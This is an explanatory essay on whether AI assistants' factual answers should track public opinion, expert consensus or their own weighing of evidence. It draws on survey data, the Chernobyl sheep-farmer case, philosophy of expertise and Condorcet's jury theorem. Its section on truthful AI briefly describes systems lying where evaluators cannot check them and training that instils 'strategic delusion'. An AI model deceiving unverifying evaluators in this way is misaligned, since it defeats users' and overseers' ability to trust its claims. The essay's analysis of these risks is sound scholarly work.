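# Public Opinion or Expert Consensus: Whose Beliefs Should Guide AI Answers to Factual Questions

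## What it means for an AI answer to follow someone's beliefs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write replies word by word. People ask them factual questions, such as whether a food is safe, what causes an illness, or when a war began. On many of these questions, the public and specialists disagree. An answer can match what most people believe, match what most specialists believe, blend the two, or follow the evidence as the system weighs it. Each of these is a possible *target*, meaning the standard that an answer should match.

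The members of a group rarely all believe the same thing. The group's *belief distribution* is how its members divide over the possible answers, or how confident each member is. An AI answer that "follows the experts" could therefore repeat what most of them think, vary from one conversation to the next in proportion to their split, or describe the split to the reader. These approaches lead to very different replies, even on a yes-or-no question.

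### Questions of fact and questions of value

An *empirical question* is about how the world is, and evidence could in principle settle it. For example, researchers can test whether a pesticide kills honeybees at the dose farmers usually spray by exposing some hives, leaving others alone and comparing how many bees die. Evidence alone can't settle whether the government should ban the pesticide, because the answer also depends on how much weight a person gives to bees, the price of fruit and farmers' incomes. Two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about the ban. A user who asks "Is this pesticide bad?" is asking both questions, and a good reply separates them.

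Ordinary speech blurs the line between questions of fact and questions of value. In a Pew Research Center survey, reported by the trade publication GovTech in *How does the public compare with scientists on key issues?*, 68 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) called food grown with pesticides safe to eat, compared with 28 percent of the US public. But calling food "safe" also involves judging how much risk is acceptable. A chemist and a parent may agree about the residue on an apple and differ over whether anyone should have to accept it, so some of that 40-point gap may reflect different values. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reserves pluralism for disagreements that facts cannot resolve, partly because people differ over which facts matter. That supports laying out several positions on a pesticide ban, but not using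 public opinion to decide whether the pesticide kills bees.

Suppose 90 percent of the relevant experts and 40 percent of the public answer yes to the narrow question of whether the pesticide kills honeybees. Pew Research Center's *5 key findings on what Americans and scientists think about science* (2015) reports a similar gap on genetically modified foods, which 88 percent of AAAS scientists and 37 percent of the US public considered generally safe to eat. It was the widest gap among the 13 issues the survey compared.

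### How a target gets into a model

A model can acquire a target without anyone choosing one. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If the bee question is answered "yes" in a share *q* of cases in this text and "no" in the rest, and the model gives "yes" the probability *p*, then the quantity that training reduces, the cross-entropy, averages −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). It is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to give each answer about as often as the writers of its text gave it, as *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out.

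Who those writers are depends on what the developers collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model with openly documented training data, lists 76.1 percent of the text as web pages, 13.6 percent as academic PDFs, 0.86 percent as papers from the preprint server arXiv, and 0.04 percent as Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined. Most of the rest is computer code and mathematics. The developers also used a classifier to score web pages for quality. They gave it plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of poor text. A page scores high if it resembles the good examples, whether or not its claims are true.

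Even a fair sample of web text would be a poor measure of public opinion, because people write more about what strikes them as unusual. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The share of sentences saying that the pesticide kills bees could therefore differ a good deal from the share of people who believe it does, and even more from the share of entomologists who do.

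*Post-training* comes next and turns the text predictor into an assistant. In its best-known form, human raters compare candidate replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the developers adjust the language model until its replies score well. The raters are typically crowdsourced workers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For GPT-3, OpenAI selected raters with a high rate of agreement, 76 percent, while Anthropic's researchers observed 63 percent agreement among theirs. Selecting raters for agreement makes their ratings consistent, but it doesn't ensure that any of them know the subject of a question, such as bees.

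Raters can also shape a factual answer without holding any view on its subject. In experiments from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average and statements expressing doubt −1.86, and the human raters whose choices the study examined showed a similar dislike of hedging. If experts are 90 percent sure of a claim, this preference favours an answer that omits their remaining doubt. Ratings can also be unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Because those were judgements of harm, the figure does not apply directly to questions of fact.

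Developers now also write down how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses its constitution to generate practice conversations and rank possible replies, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. A company can use such a document to state openly what its model's answers should follow. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, which puts the evidence above any group's opinion. But millions of web writers and some paid raters have already shaped the model, and Anthropic concedes that its behaviour may not match the document.

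### Three forms of pluralism

Ordinary post-training tends to average people's preferences into one. *Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to instead build models that reflect the variety of human views. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that this departs from the usual assumption in machine learning that each task has a single ground truth. The bee question does have a single ground truth, which raises the question of how pluralism applies to it. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism, and their definitions are now standard.

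Under *Overton pluralism*, a single response sets out every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They count it as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it.

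Both definitions let an answer qualify through either evidence or popularity, which causes problems for empirical questions. Suppose the evidence that the pesticide kills bees is strong but not conclusive, and only 40 percent of the public believe it does. "Yes" then doesn't qualify as correct, while "no" qualifies as reasonable just because 60 percent of the public believe it. An Overton-pluralistic reply would present both, and a reader could easily conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced. This is *false balance*, the presentation of two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. That makes Overton-pluralistic replies much more usable for factual questions, though someone must still decide whose support counts.

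*Steerable pluralism* requires a model to faithfully adopt a perspective when a user requests one. A user might reasonably ask, "How would a beekeeper answer this?", and a faithful reply is a factual claim about what beekeepers think. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a change in the reply does not prove that it is faithful, since a model may respond to the word "beekeeper" with a stereotype. But most users ask whether the pesticide kills bees without naming a perspective, and steerable pluralism does not determine what answer they should get.

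*Distributional pluralism* is the requirement that a model give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 40 percent of the population says yes, the model should answer yes in 40 percent of conversations. Researchers who use models to pilot surveys or simulate communities want this because an accurate simulation has to reproduce the public's errors. An assistant that answers factual questions has a different purpose. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model meeting this requirement will often repeat common opinions even when they are harmful, and they ask who the target population of a general-purpose model could be.

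The definition allows a developer to choose experts as that population, but the field has mostly focused on other groups. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and sorted the groups that a model might match into general populations, countries or regions, and social or demographic subgroups. Their scheme has no category for people chosen for their knowledge of the subject. That suits their example of whether a city should have more car-free streets, where residents' wishes are a large part of what matters, but residents' wishes don't determine whether bees survive.

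### One question, four outputs

Askell and colleagues recommend imagining that 1,000 different users send a model the same message, because choosing a response then looks more like setting a policy than making an individual choice. They suggest this for risky requests, but it works equally well for factual questions. Here are four policies for the bee question, to which 90 percent of experts and 40 percent of the public answer yes.

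| Policy | What 1,000 users read, on average | Chance that two users read opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample an answer from the public | 600 read "no", 400 read "yes" | 48% |
| Sample an answer from the experts | 100 read "no", 900 read "yes" | 18% |
| Report both distributions | All read that 90% of experts and 40% of the public say yes | 0% |
| State a single probability | All read the same figure, for example "95% likely" | 0% |

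Using the experts' beliefs instead of the public's cuts the number of users who read "no" from 600 to 100. The procedure is still odd, because those 100 users asked the same question as everyone else, on the same evidence, and got the opposite answer by chance. They also can't tell from the reply that they got the minority view.

Sampling also lowers accuracy. Suppose the evidence makes "yes" 90 percent likely. A model that always answers yes is right with probability 0.9. A model that answers yes in a random share *q* of conversations is right with probability 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which is 0.82 when *q* is the experts' 90 percent and 0.42 when *q* is the public's 40 percent. Accuracy rises until *q* reaches 1, so the most accurate single-word policy never samples. Wagner and Abend state the general rule that a predictor that aims at accuracy should always give the most likely answer, and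 that matching a distribution makes it less accurate.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a failure when a model reduces the range of valid responses to a few clichés, which is surely right for a request such as "suggest a novel". But the bee question has one valid answer, and if users ought to know that others disagree, telling them works better than sampling. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a population in which 80 percent think the Earth is round, 10 percent think it is flat and 10 percent are unsure. A model that samples from this population will confidently assert that the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. If it reports the division instead, every user gets the same information and none gets a confident falsehood. The argument also holds when the minority isn't wrong. If the dissenting tenth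 of bee experts had a serious point, sampling would still hide it from the 900 users who read a bare "yes".

Reporting how many experts and members of the public hold a belief also has weaknesses. For most questions nobody has surveyed either group, so a model would have to estimate the percentages and might make them up. The reader also has to work out what the split means. Someone who distrusts specialists, or who does not know that most of the 40 percent have never read a study on bees, may draw the wrong conclusion even if both numbers are accurate.

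The single probability does that work for the reader but hides who disagrees. A model also can't copy it from the share of experts who say yes. Ninety percent of experts might say yes while each feels only 60 percent sure, or while each feels 99 percent sure, and they might all be relying on the same experiment. The chance that the pesticide kills bees could therefore be well above or well below 90 percent. Opinion pools, which are formulas that combine several people's probabilities into one, can give different results from the same panel. An assistant can state both the probability and the split in a sentence or two.

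### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Present-day assistants are much better at reporting a distribution than at sampling from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o to choose option A with probability 70 percent and option B with probability 30 percent. It chose A in all 200 separate calls. When asked to describe the distribution, the same model gave 70 and 30. Reversing the percentages moved every answer to B, so the model was processing the instruction but could not carry it out one draw at a time. The study used gpt-4o for most of its tests, but five other model families showed a similar fixation when asked for random numbers.

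The weakness grows with post-training. In the OLMo-2 models, whose developers released every stage, Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the requested and the actual distribution, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. In the bee example, the distance between the experts and the public is 0.5. In OLMo-2, the distance was 0.236 after pretraining and rose at each later stage, reaching 0.442. Wagner and Abend's explanation is that raters reward individual replies rather than distributions of replies, so a model earns the highest reward by always giving the favourite reply.

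On the bee question, then, a deployed assistant will probably give nearly all 1,000 users the same answer, rather than telling 900 yes and 100 no. If it gives the public's answer, nearly all of them, rather than 600, will read "no".

Distributions that a model reports directly come closer to what people think than those built from simulated respondents. On 100 questions from US opinion surveys, Jang and colleagues found a distance of 0.22 from the real answers when the model described the population's views in one reply, and 0.46 when it answered as one invented respondent after another. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same advantage for most general-purpose models. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), however, one model's stated distributions matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions, because Mongolian answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options. A model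 that spreads its percentages evenly because it has only a vague idea of a population's views can therefore seem well informed when that population is evenly divided.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 percent of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 80 percent should prove true. Testing this takes many questions whose answers are settled. If the model assigns a 95 percent probability to the claim that the pesticide harms bees, and the pesticide turns out to be harmless, the model may have been overconfident, or this may have been the one case in twenty that a calibrated model would get wrong.

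"Calibrated" also has a second use. Sorensen and colleagues call a model well calibrated to a population when it gives each answer as often as that population does. Hu and colleagues separate the two uses by saying that confidence in a claim should track whether the claim is correct, while a spread of outputs should track some reference distribution. A model that says yes to the bee question in 40 percent of conversations is perfectly calibrated to the public, but a reader who took that 40 percent for the chance that the pesticide kills bees would be badly misled. Wagner and Abend find this mistake in published research that treats the share of people who choose a label as the probability that the label is right.

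Calibration in the sense of accuracy is also a weak requirement. A model that answered "50 percent" to a thousand yes-or-no questions, half of them with the answer yes, would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A useful model must also give probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent when the evidence supports them. Wagner and Abend, who argue for explicit probabilities, concede that the probabilities in models' answers are often poorly calibrated, though better calibrated than those researchers infer from a model's internal word probabilities. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how models are scored. Most tests mark an answer right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty, so guessing scores higher.

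## Arguments for following the public, the experts or the evidence itself

Most arguments about whose beliefs should guide AI answers come from two debates that predate language models. Sociologists of science have asked how much say the public should have when governments act on technical advice. Philosophers have asked when someone who knows little about a subject should trust someone who claims to know more. Some of the conclusions change for AI, because neither debate was about a single adviser that talks to millions of people.

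### The public

One argument for following the public starts from power:

1. Whoever decides what a widely used assistant says has great influence over what people believe.
2. No small group should have that much influence over everyone else.
3. Specialists are a small group, and so are the staff of an AI company.
4. Therefore an assistant's answers should match what the public believes.

The premises are plausible, but they are about who should have authority over the assistant, and the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A public with full authority could still instruct the assistant to report the best available evidence. Elected parliaments do something similar when they set up a statistics office and let it count the unemployed. An assistant that repeated the majority's belief to everyone would also be influential, because it would entrench that belief even where the minority was right.

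Another argument rests on what ordinary people know:

1. Laypeople know relevant things that accredited experts do not.
2. An answer that ignores relevant knowledge is more likely to be wrong.
3. Therefore an assistant should give weight to what the public believes, and not only to what experts believe.

Unlike the jury theorem, a mathematical result about when majorities are reliable, this argument depends on particular things that people have learned from experience. The best-known example comes from *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), for which the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England.

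### Sheep farmers and scientists after Chernobyl

In May 1986, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the Cumbrian hills. Scientists and politicians first called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. At one point it covered more than 4,000 British farms, and about 150 farms in Cumbria were still under restriction when Wynne published his study in 1992.

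The forecasts failed because the scientists based their model on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the plants kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating the plants. Farmers who followed the scientists' advice to keep their lambs until caesium levels fell lost their compensation, because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

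The farmers knew several things that the scientists needed to know. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but the valleys have so little grass that one farmer said they would soon be a desert. In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral called bentonite on hillside plots to see whether it would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep in on the plots to compare them. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

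The farmers were much less reliable about the source of the caesium than about sheep and grazing. Many suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the contamination matched Chernobyl's ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which was about two to one, whereas older material from Sellafield would show about ten to one. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were therefore right to doubt the official account, but one of them told Wynne that quite a lot of local farmers thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl, which was also wrong.

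Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, agree that the scientists should have listened, but they deny that the case reveals knowledge in the public at large. The farmers were experts without certificates, a small group with long, specialised experience that most people, including most scientists, lacked. In a poll of the British public, their answers would have been far outnumbered. Collins and Evans imagine that some London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained the rights of ownership, but the knowledge of sheep would have stayed with the farmers. Having a right to a say in a decision is therefore different from being able to answer the factual question behind it, and this difference is also a problem for the argument from power.

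Collins and Evans also describe cases in which the public played too large a part. In December 1984, US agencies deliberately crashed an airliner carrying a kerosene meant to make fires less likely. Television viewers saw the plane burn, and newspapers declared the fuel a failure. But specialists recognized that the crash had been more severe than planned, that a steel pylon had entered an engine, and that some passengers could have escaped. An assistant that matched public opinion that week would also have called the fuel a failure.

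On this view, scientists who speak outside their specialism are also members of the public. That counts against treating a survey of AAAS members, who come from many fields, as a measure of expert belief about genetically modified food. But Collins and Evans admit that, beyond appealing to the ways of Western science, they have almost nothing to say about which fields count, such as why astronomy is relevant to a question and astrology is not. A developer who wants a model to follow the experts has to decide, for every subject, which fields count.

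Wynne's study also contains a point in favour of experts. Some ecologists told him afterwards that they had known the contamination would last and had told the government, which ignored them. If they remembered correctly, some accredited specialists already had the right answer about the soil, but the government listened to the wrong specialists.

In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), Wynne replies that Collins and Evans misread the dispute. He accepts that scientists know more about technical questions within their training. But people who reject official advice often have a different question, such as whether they can trust the institution that runs the plant, while officials assume the only issue is the size of the risk. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant whether a pesticide is safe may want to know who tested it and who paid for the tests, and toxicologists'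 agreement about the dose does not answer that. This is a good reason to let the public influence which questions an assistant addresses, but it doesn't make majority belief a good guide to the answers.

### The experts

The argument for experts is about accuracy:

1. On a specialised question, people who have studied the subject are right more often than people who have not.
2. Someone who cannot settle a question alone will be right more often by adopting the belief of whoever is right more often.
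3. Therefore an assistant should tell users what the relevant experts believe.

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, disputes the claim that experts are right more often. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. This is a serious problem for an assistant that passes on experts' guesses. It matters less when a field has settled a question by measurement and the expert is reporting the result, as when an entomologist says that a pesticide killed the bees in twenty field trials. The case for experts is therefore stronger in some fields than in others, and a model that follows them needs a way to identify those fields.

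In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, so a reputation for expertise is not enough. The novice cannot check most of what the rivals say because much of it is *esoteric*, meaning that only people with training can tell whether it is true. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might still use.

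| Evidence | What a novice can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals' arguments | Whether one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves some unanswered | A polished debater can seem better informed than a real specialist |
| Agreement from other experts | How many side with each rival | Some may only be repeating what others said |
| Credentials and ratings | Whether other specialists consider the person competent | A profession can award credentials for skills it doesn't have |
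| Interests and biases | Whether the expert gains from one of the answers | Outsiders can rarely see a bias that a whole field shares |
| Track record | How often the expert was right before | A novice can seldom find it out |

Research conclusions can differ greatly with the sponsor's interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

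His analysis of agreement matters most for AI, because "follow the experts" usually means "follow most of them". Let *H* be the claim that a pesticide kills bees. Suppose that an expert, X, would believe *H* with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Learning that X believes *H* multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a novice who began at 50 percent should move to 80 percent. Now a second expert, Y, agrees. The odds grow by a further factor:

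P(Y believes *H*, given that X does and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H*, given that X does and *H* is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, the factor is again 4, and the novice should be about 94 percent sure. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and the novice should stay at 80 percent. The same holds if Y follows X only 40 percent of the time, provided that Y is just as likely to do so when *H* is false, and even a thousand such followers wouldn't change the result. Y can also add evidence by reading X's argument, looking hard for flaws and finding none, because Y might have caught a mistake.

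Goldman concludes that near-unanimity among experts who criticise one another is usually good evidence, but a modest majority often is not, because the minority may be more reliable or more independent. Pretraining does not separate independent sources from copies, so a thousand web pages copied from one press release count a thousand times.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence novices have for recognising an expert. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she knows something they don't, and can extend some trust to the people she trains. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally check predictions this way, and that a juror cannot look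 up an expert witness's past predictions. An assistant that can search the literature is better placed to compare old forecasts with results, or to find out who funded a study.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) also proposed criteria laypeople can use to judge scientific testimony, and a Reuters Institute paper (2026) includes them in a chapter for journalists on whom to trust.

### Whether an expert's belief should replace a user's own reasons

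The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that once a user has found a reliable expert, the expert's belief should replace the user's own reasons. The user still has those reasons but does not weigh them against what the expert said. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who accepts the law's authority and stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry. Jennifer Lackey sets out and criticises Zagzebski's view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018).

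Zagzebski mainly relies on an argument about track records from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority is right more often than I am, I fall back on my own higher error rate every time I overrule it. She illustrates this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red light flashes otherwise. Rats always predict green and are right 75 percent of the time, while people predict green in about 75 percent of trials and are right only 62.5 percent of the time. Similarly, a model that samples its answers is less accurate than one that always gives the most likely one.

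Lackey objects that a cult member may sincerely judge the cult's leader to be the best guide to the truth, and that on Zagzebski's view the member's resulting beliefs would be rational. She also objects that people can't use the view to choose between two authorities who disagree, because choosing requires weighing, which Zagzebski rules out. Zagzebski responds to the general worry about absurd advice by saying that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour has grounds to stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by weighing it against other things the patient knows.

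This answer seems right, but Lackey's further claim, that people would do even better by following an authority *except* when its advice is highly doubtful, depends on how good they are at spotting its mistakes. Suppose that experts are right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, that a user is right on 60 percent, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 42 percent of questions, and the experts are right in 86 percent of those disagreements. A user who always defers is right 90 percent of the time, while one who overrules the experts in a random half of the disagreements is right 75 percent of the time. Overruling helps only where the experts are more likely to be wrong than right, and feeling certain is a poor guide to whether they are. That condition held for the farmers who doubted the advice about valley grass, but it doesn't hold for most users who doubt a well-supported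 medical finding.

Lackey instead treats experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence and who can explain it. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, who has seen none of a patient's test results but tells him that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague said so. Her statement is true, and she may know it is, but she cannot answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey thinks an expert should not assert something flatly on that basis. An assistant that reports "90 percent of experts say yes" and has no other information about the subject would be in Matilda's position. To follow the experts properly, it would need access to their reasons as well as their verdict.

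### The evidence as the model weighs it

Once a model has the experts' reasons, it can assess them, and it may disagree. The argument for letting it do so runs as follows:

1. An answer to an empirical question is correct if it matches the world, whatever any group believes.
2. Experts' beliefs are strong evidence about the world, but a field can miss things, especially findings from a neighbouring field.
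3. A model that has read across many fields can sometimes weigh the evidence better than the specialists do.
4. Therefore an assistant should say what the evidence supports, by its own assessment.

This approach might prevent failures like the Cumbrian forecasts, since a reader of soil ecology could have told the radiation scientists that peat behaves differently from clay. On most questions, however, the model's assessment should agree with the experts', because the experts' agreement with one another is itself much of the evidence. The two targets differ only when the model's assessment is that a field is mistaken. Experts do sometimes overturn their field's consensus, but that history does not show that any particular dissenter is right.

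The main objection to having an AI follow the evidence itself is that users can't check its answers. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) explains that even professional evaluators struggle to do this. When a system understands a topic better than they do and makes a claim they can't verify, they can either penalise the claim, which wastes the system's knowledge, or accept it, which lets the system lie freely. In 2021 a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost any question. Evans and colleagues expected AI to overtake people on some topics first, and it since has, so evaluators already face this problem.

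A shared model also changes how errors spread. Suppose 1,000 people ask 1,000 separate advisers about the pesticide, and each adviser is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. About 100 people will get a wrong answer, and they can discover this by comparing answers with other people. If all 1,000 ask one model that is right with probability 0.95 and gives everyone the same answer, the expected number of wrong answers falls to 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. Nobody hears a different answer that might prompt them to check. An assistant that follows experts has this problem too, though critics can find the experts' published reasoning and challenge it in public.

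The best reply is to let the model dissent, but openly and with suitable doubt. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, meaning claims so likely to be false that AI systems of the time should have noticed. A flat statement that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment would fail this standard, because economists reasonably disagree. A system could still say that a high minimum wage does not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people read the evidence differently. Even a system that thought the Earth was flat could say so, if it spoke tentatively and mentioned that almost every scientist disagrees. They suggest that the standard might require a system to state the consensus whenever the system contradicts it. Anthropic's constitution leaves room for the same approach, since it allows Claude to disagree with experts.

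Users can also question the model. Evans and colleagues suggest asking, for instance, whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. A system that had left out an important objection would have to admit it or give a more obviously false answer. Such questions help against selective answers, but much less against sincere mistakes, because a model that is wrong about the pesticide will probably also be wrong about what a day's research would show.

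Sincerity is also a weak safeguard because training could give a system false beliefs. Evans and colleagues distinguish *honesty*, saying only what one believes, from *truthfulness*, saying only what is true. If a developer rewards false statements but checks only for honesty, the system has an incentive to believe the falsehoods, a problem Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. Human raters already reward confident wording over expressions of doubt, so training could plausibly distort a model's own assessment in this way. Evans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check a system's statements against the facts rather than against its beliefs. "The evidence as the model weighs it" is a defensible target only for models that have done well in such checks on questions with known answers.

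### Who controls the standard

Enforcing a truthfulness standard requires a body to judge what is true, and control of that body would be tempting. Evans and colleagues describe how a government could appoint sympathetic judges who issue slanted rulings. Later judges could then rely on those rulings as precedent, or on AI systems that the earlier judges certified as truthful, and the errors would persist for years. Even without bad intent, a standard could make errors in current opinion harder to correct.

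They suggest basing judgements on external evidence instead of precedent, and marking many judgements as provisional. They would see it as a warning sign if a rule stopped AI systems from expressing an opinion no matter how many caveats the systems added. They also consider having several evaluating bodies, so that no single actor decides what counts as true, but note that adding bodies makes it more likely that someone will capture at least one. Decentralised systems such as Wikipedia and prediction markets may be harder to capture.

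Making public opinion or expert consensus the target would not avoid this danger, because an institution would still have to write the survey question and decide whom to ask, or choose which experts count. A captured list of approved experts could do as much damage as a captured truth standard, and would probably look more respectable.

### What respect for users' autonomy requires

Many people feel that an assistant should leave users to make up their own minds. This concern for autonomy does not favour the public's beliefs over those of experts, because hearing that most people believe something puts as much pressure on a user to conform as hearing that most scientists do. It is also compatible with deference, since a person can decide, for good reasons, to trust a doctor about a drug. The philosopher John Hardwig argues that it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself.

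Autonomy does support showing users the reasons and sources behind an answer. Hearing what experts believed did the Cumbrian farmers less harm than hearing it stated as a certainty, with no explanation of its basis. If the scientists had said that their forecast came from work on lowland clay, farmers who knew their own ground could have asked whether it applied to peat. Wynne listed the questions laypeople used to judge the science, including whether past predictions came true, whether the scientists were open to criticism and which institutions they belonged to. An assistant can give users information for answering all of these questions, whether it follows the experts or its own assessment.

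The requirement somewhat favors some targets over others. An assistant that follows experts can pass on the field trials behind their view. One that follows the evidence can describe how it weighed those trials, though users have to trust that the description matches what the model did. An assistant that follows the public can support its answer only with a poll, which is a very weak reason for a belief about bees. Citing the trials instead would often give the user good grounds for rejecting the answer.

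Reasons can also mislead. Lackey points out that even a person who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can usually tell which one explains things more clearly and listens better. That helps in choosing a human adviser, but post-training rewards language models for these qualities, and a model can explain a false claim as clearly as a true one. Goldman's warning about polished debaters applies with more force to a system that always answers quickly and fluently. A link to the field trials helps a sceptical user more than another paragraph of explanation, because the user can check it without relying on the model. A user who only wants a quick answer can ignore the link.

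## How to combine many people's beliefs into one probability

An assistant could combine the public's and the experts' beliefs into a single probability by giving each group some weight. Whether that probability is more accurate than the experts' alone is partly a mathematical question, and the oldest theorem on the subject favours large groups of ordinary people.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved that a majority can be much more reliable than any of its members. His jury theorem applies to a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and it makes two assumptions. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is more than one half. The voters' errors are also independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't make it any more likely that another is. For an odd number of voters *n*,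 the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 3 is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100 percent.

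By the same formula, a majority is less reliable than its individual members when those members are usually wrong. If each of 101 voters is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. In the running example, 40 percent of the public correctly answers whether a pesticide kills honeybees, so polling more people makes a wrong majority more likely. A large poll is therefore reassuring only if the typical respondent is right more than half the time on that kind of question, which the poll itself can't show.

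Groups also mix people of different ability. Suppose two laypeople, each right 60 percent of the time, join an expert who is right 90 percent of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79 percent of the time, so the expert would do better alone. But the majority of 101 such laypeople would be right more often than she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a trade-off in which adding weaker members lowers a group's average ability but makes it easier for the majority to outvote individual mistakes.

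Counting every vote equally also wastes information about how accurate each voter is. In the odds calculation that Goldman applied to agreement among experts, a "yes" from the expert, who is right 90% of the time, multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A "no" from a layperson, who is right 60% of the time, divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Five laypeople who all say no divide the odds by 7.6, and six divide them by 11.4, so it takes six to outweigh the expert, provided that everyone's errors are independent.

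### Errors that everyone shares

People's errors are rarely independent. People can make the same mistake without speaking to each other because the same thing misled them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room as possible causes. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other but doesn't remove these common causes. The forecasts for the Cumbrian hills failed in this way. Any number of radiation scientists who relied on the same observations of alkaline clay would have agreed that the caesium would soon be gone.

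Suppose the voters in Condorcet's example share the same evidence. On three quarters of questions it points the right way, and each voter is right 70 percent of the time. On the remaining quarter it is misleading, and each voter is right 30 percent of the time. Each voter is still right 60 percent of the time overall. But the majority of 101 voters is now right on almost all of the first kind of question and almost none of the second, so its accuracy falls from 98 percent to 75, and it would still be 75 percent with a million voters. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved more generally that as a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

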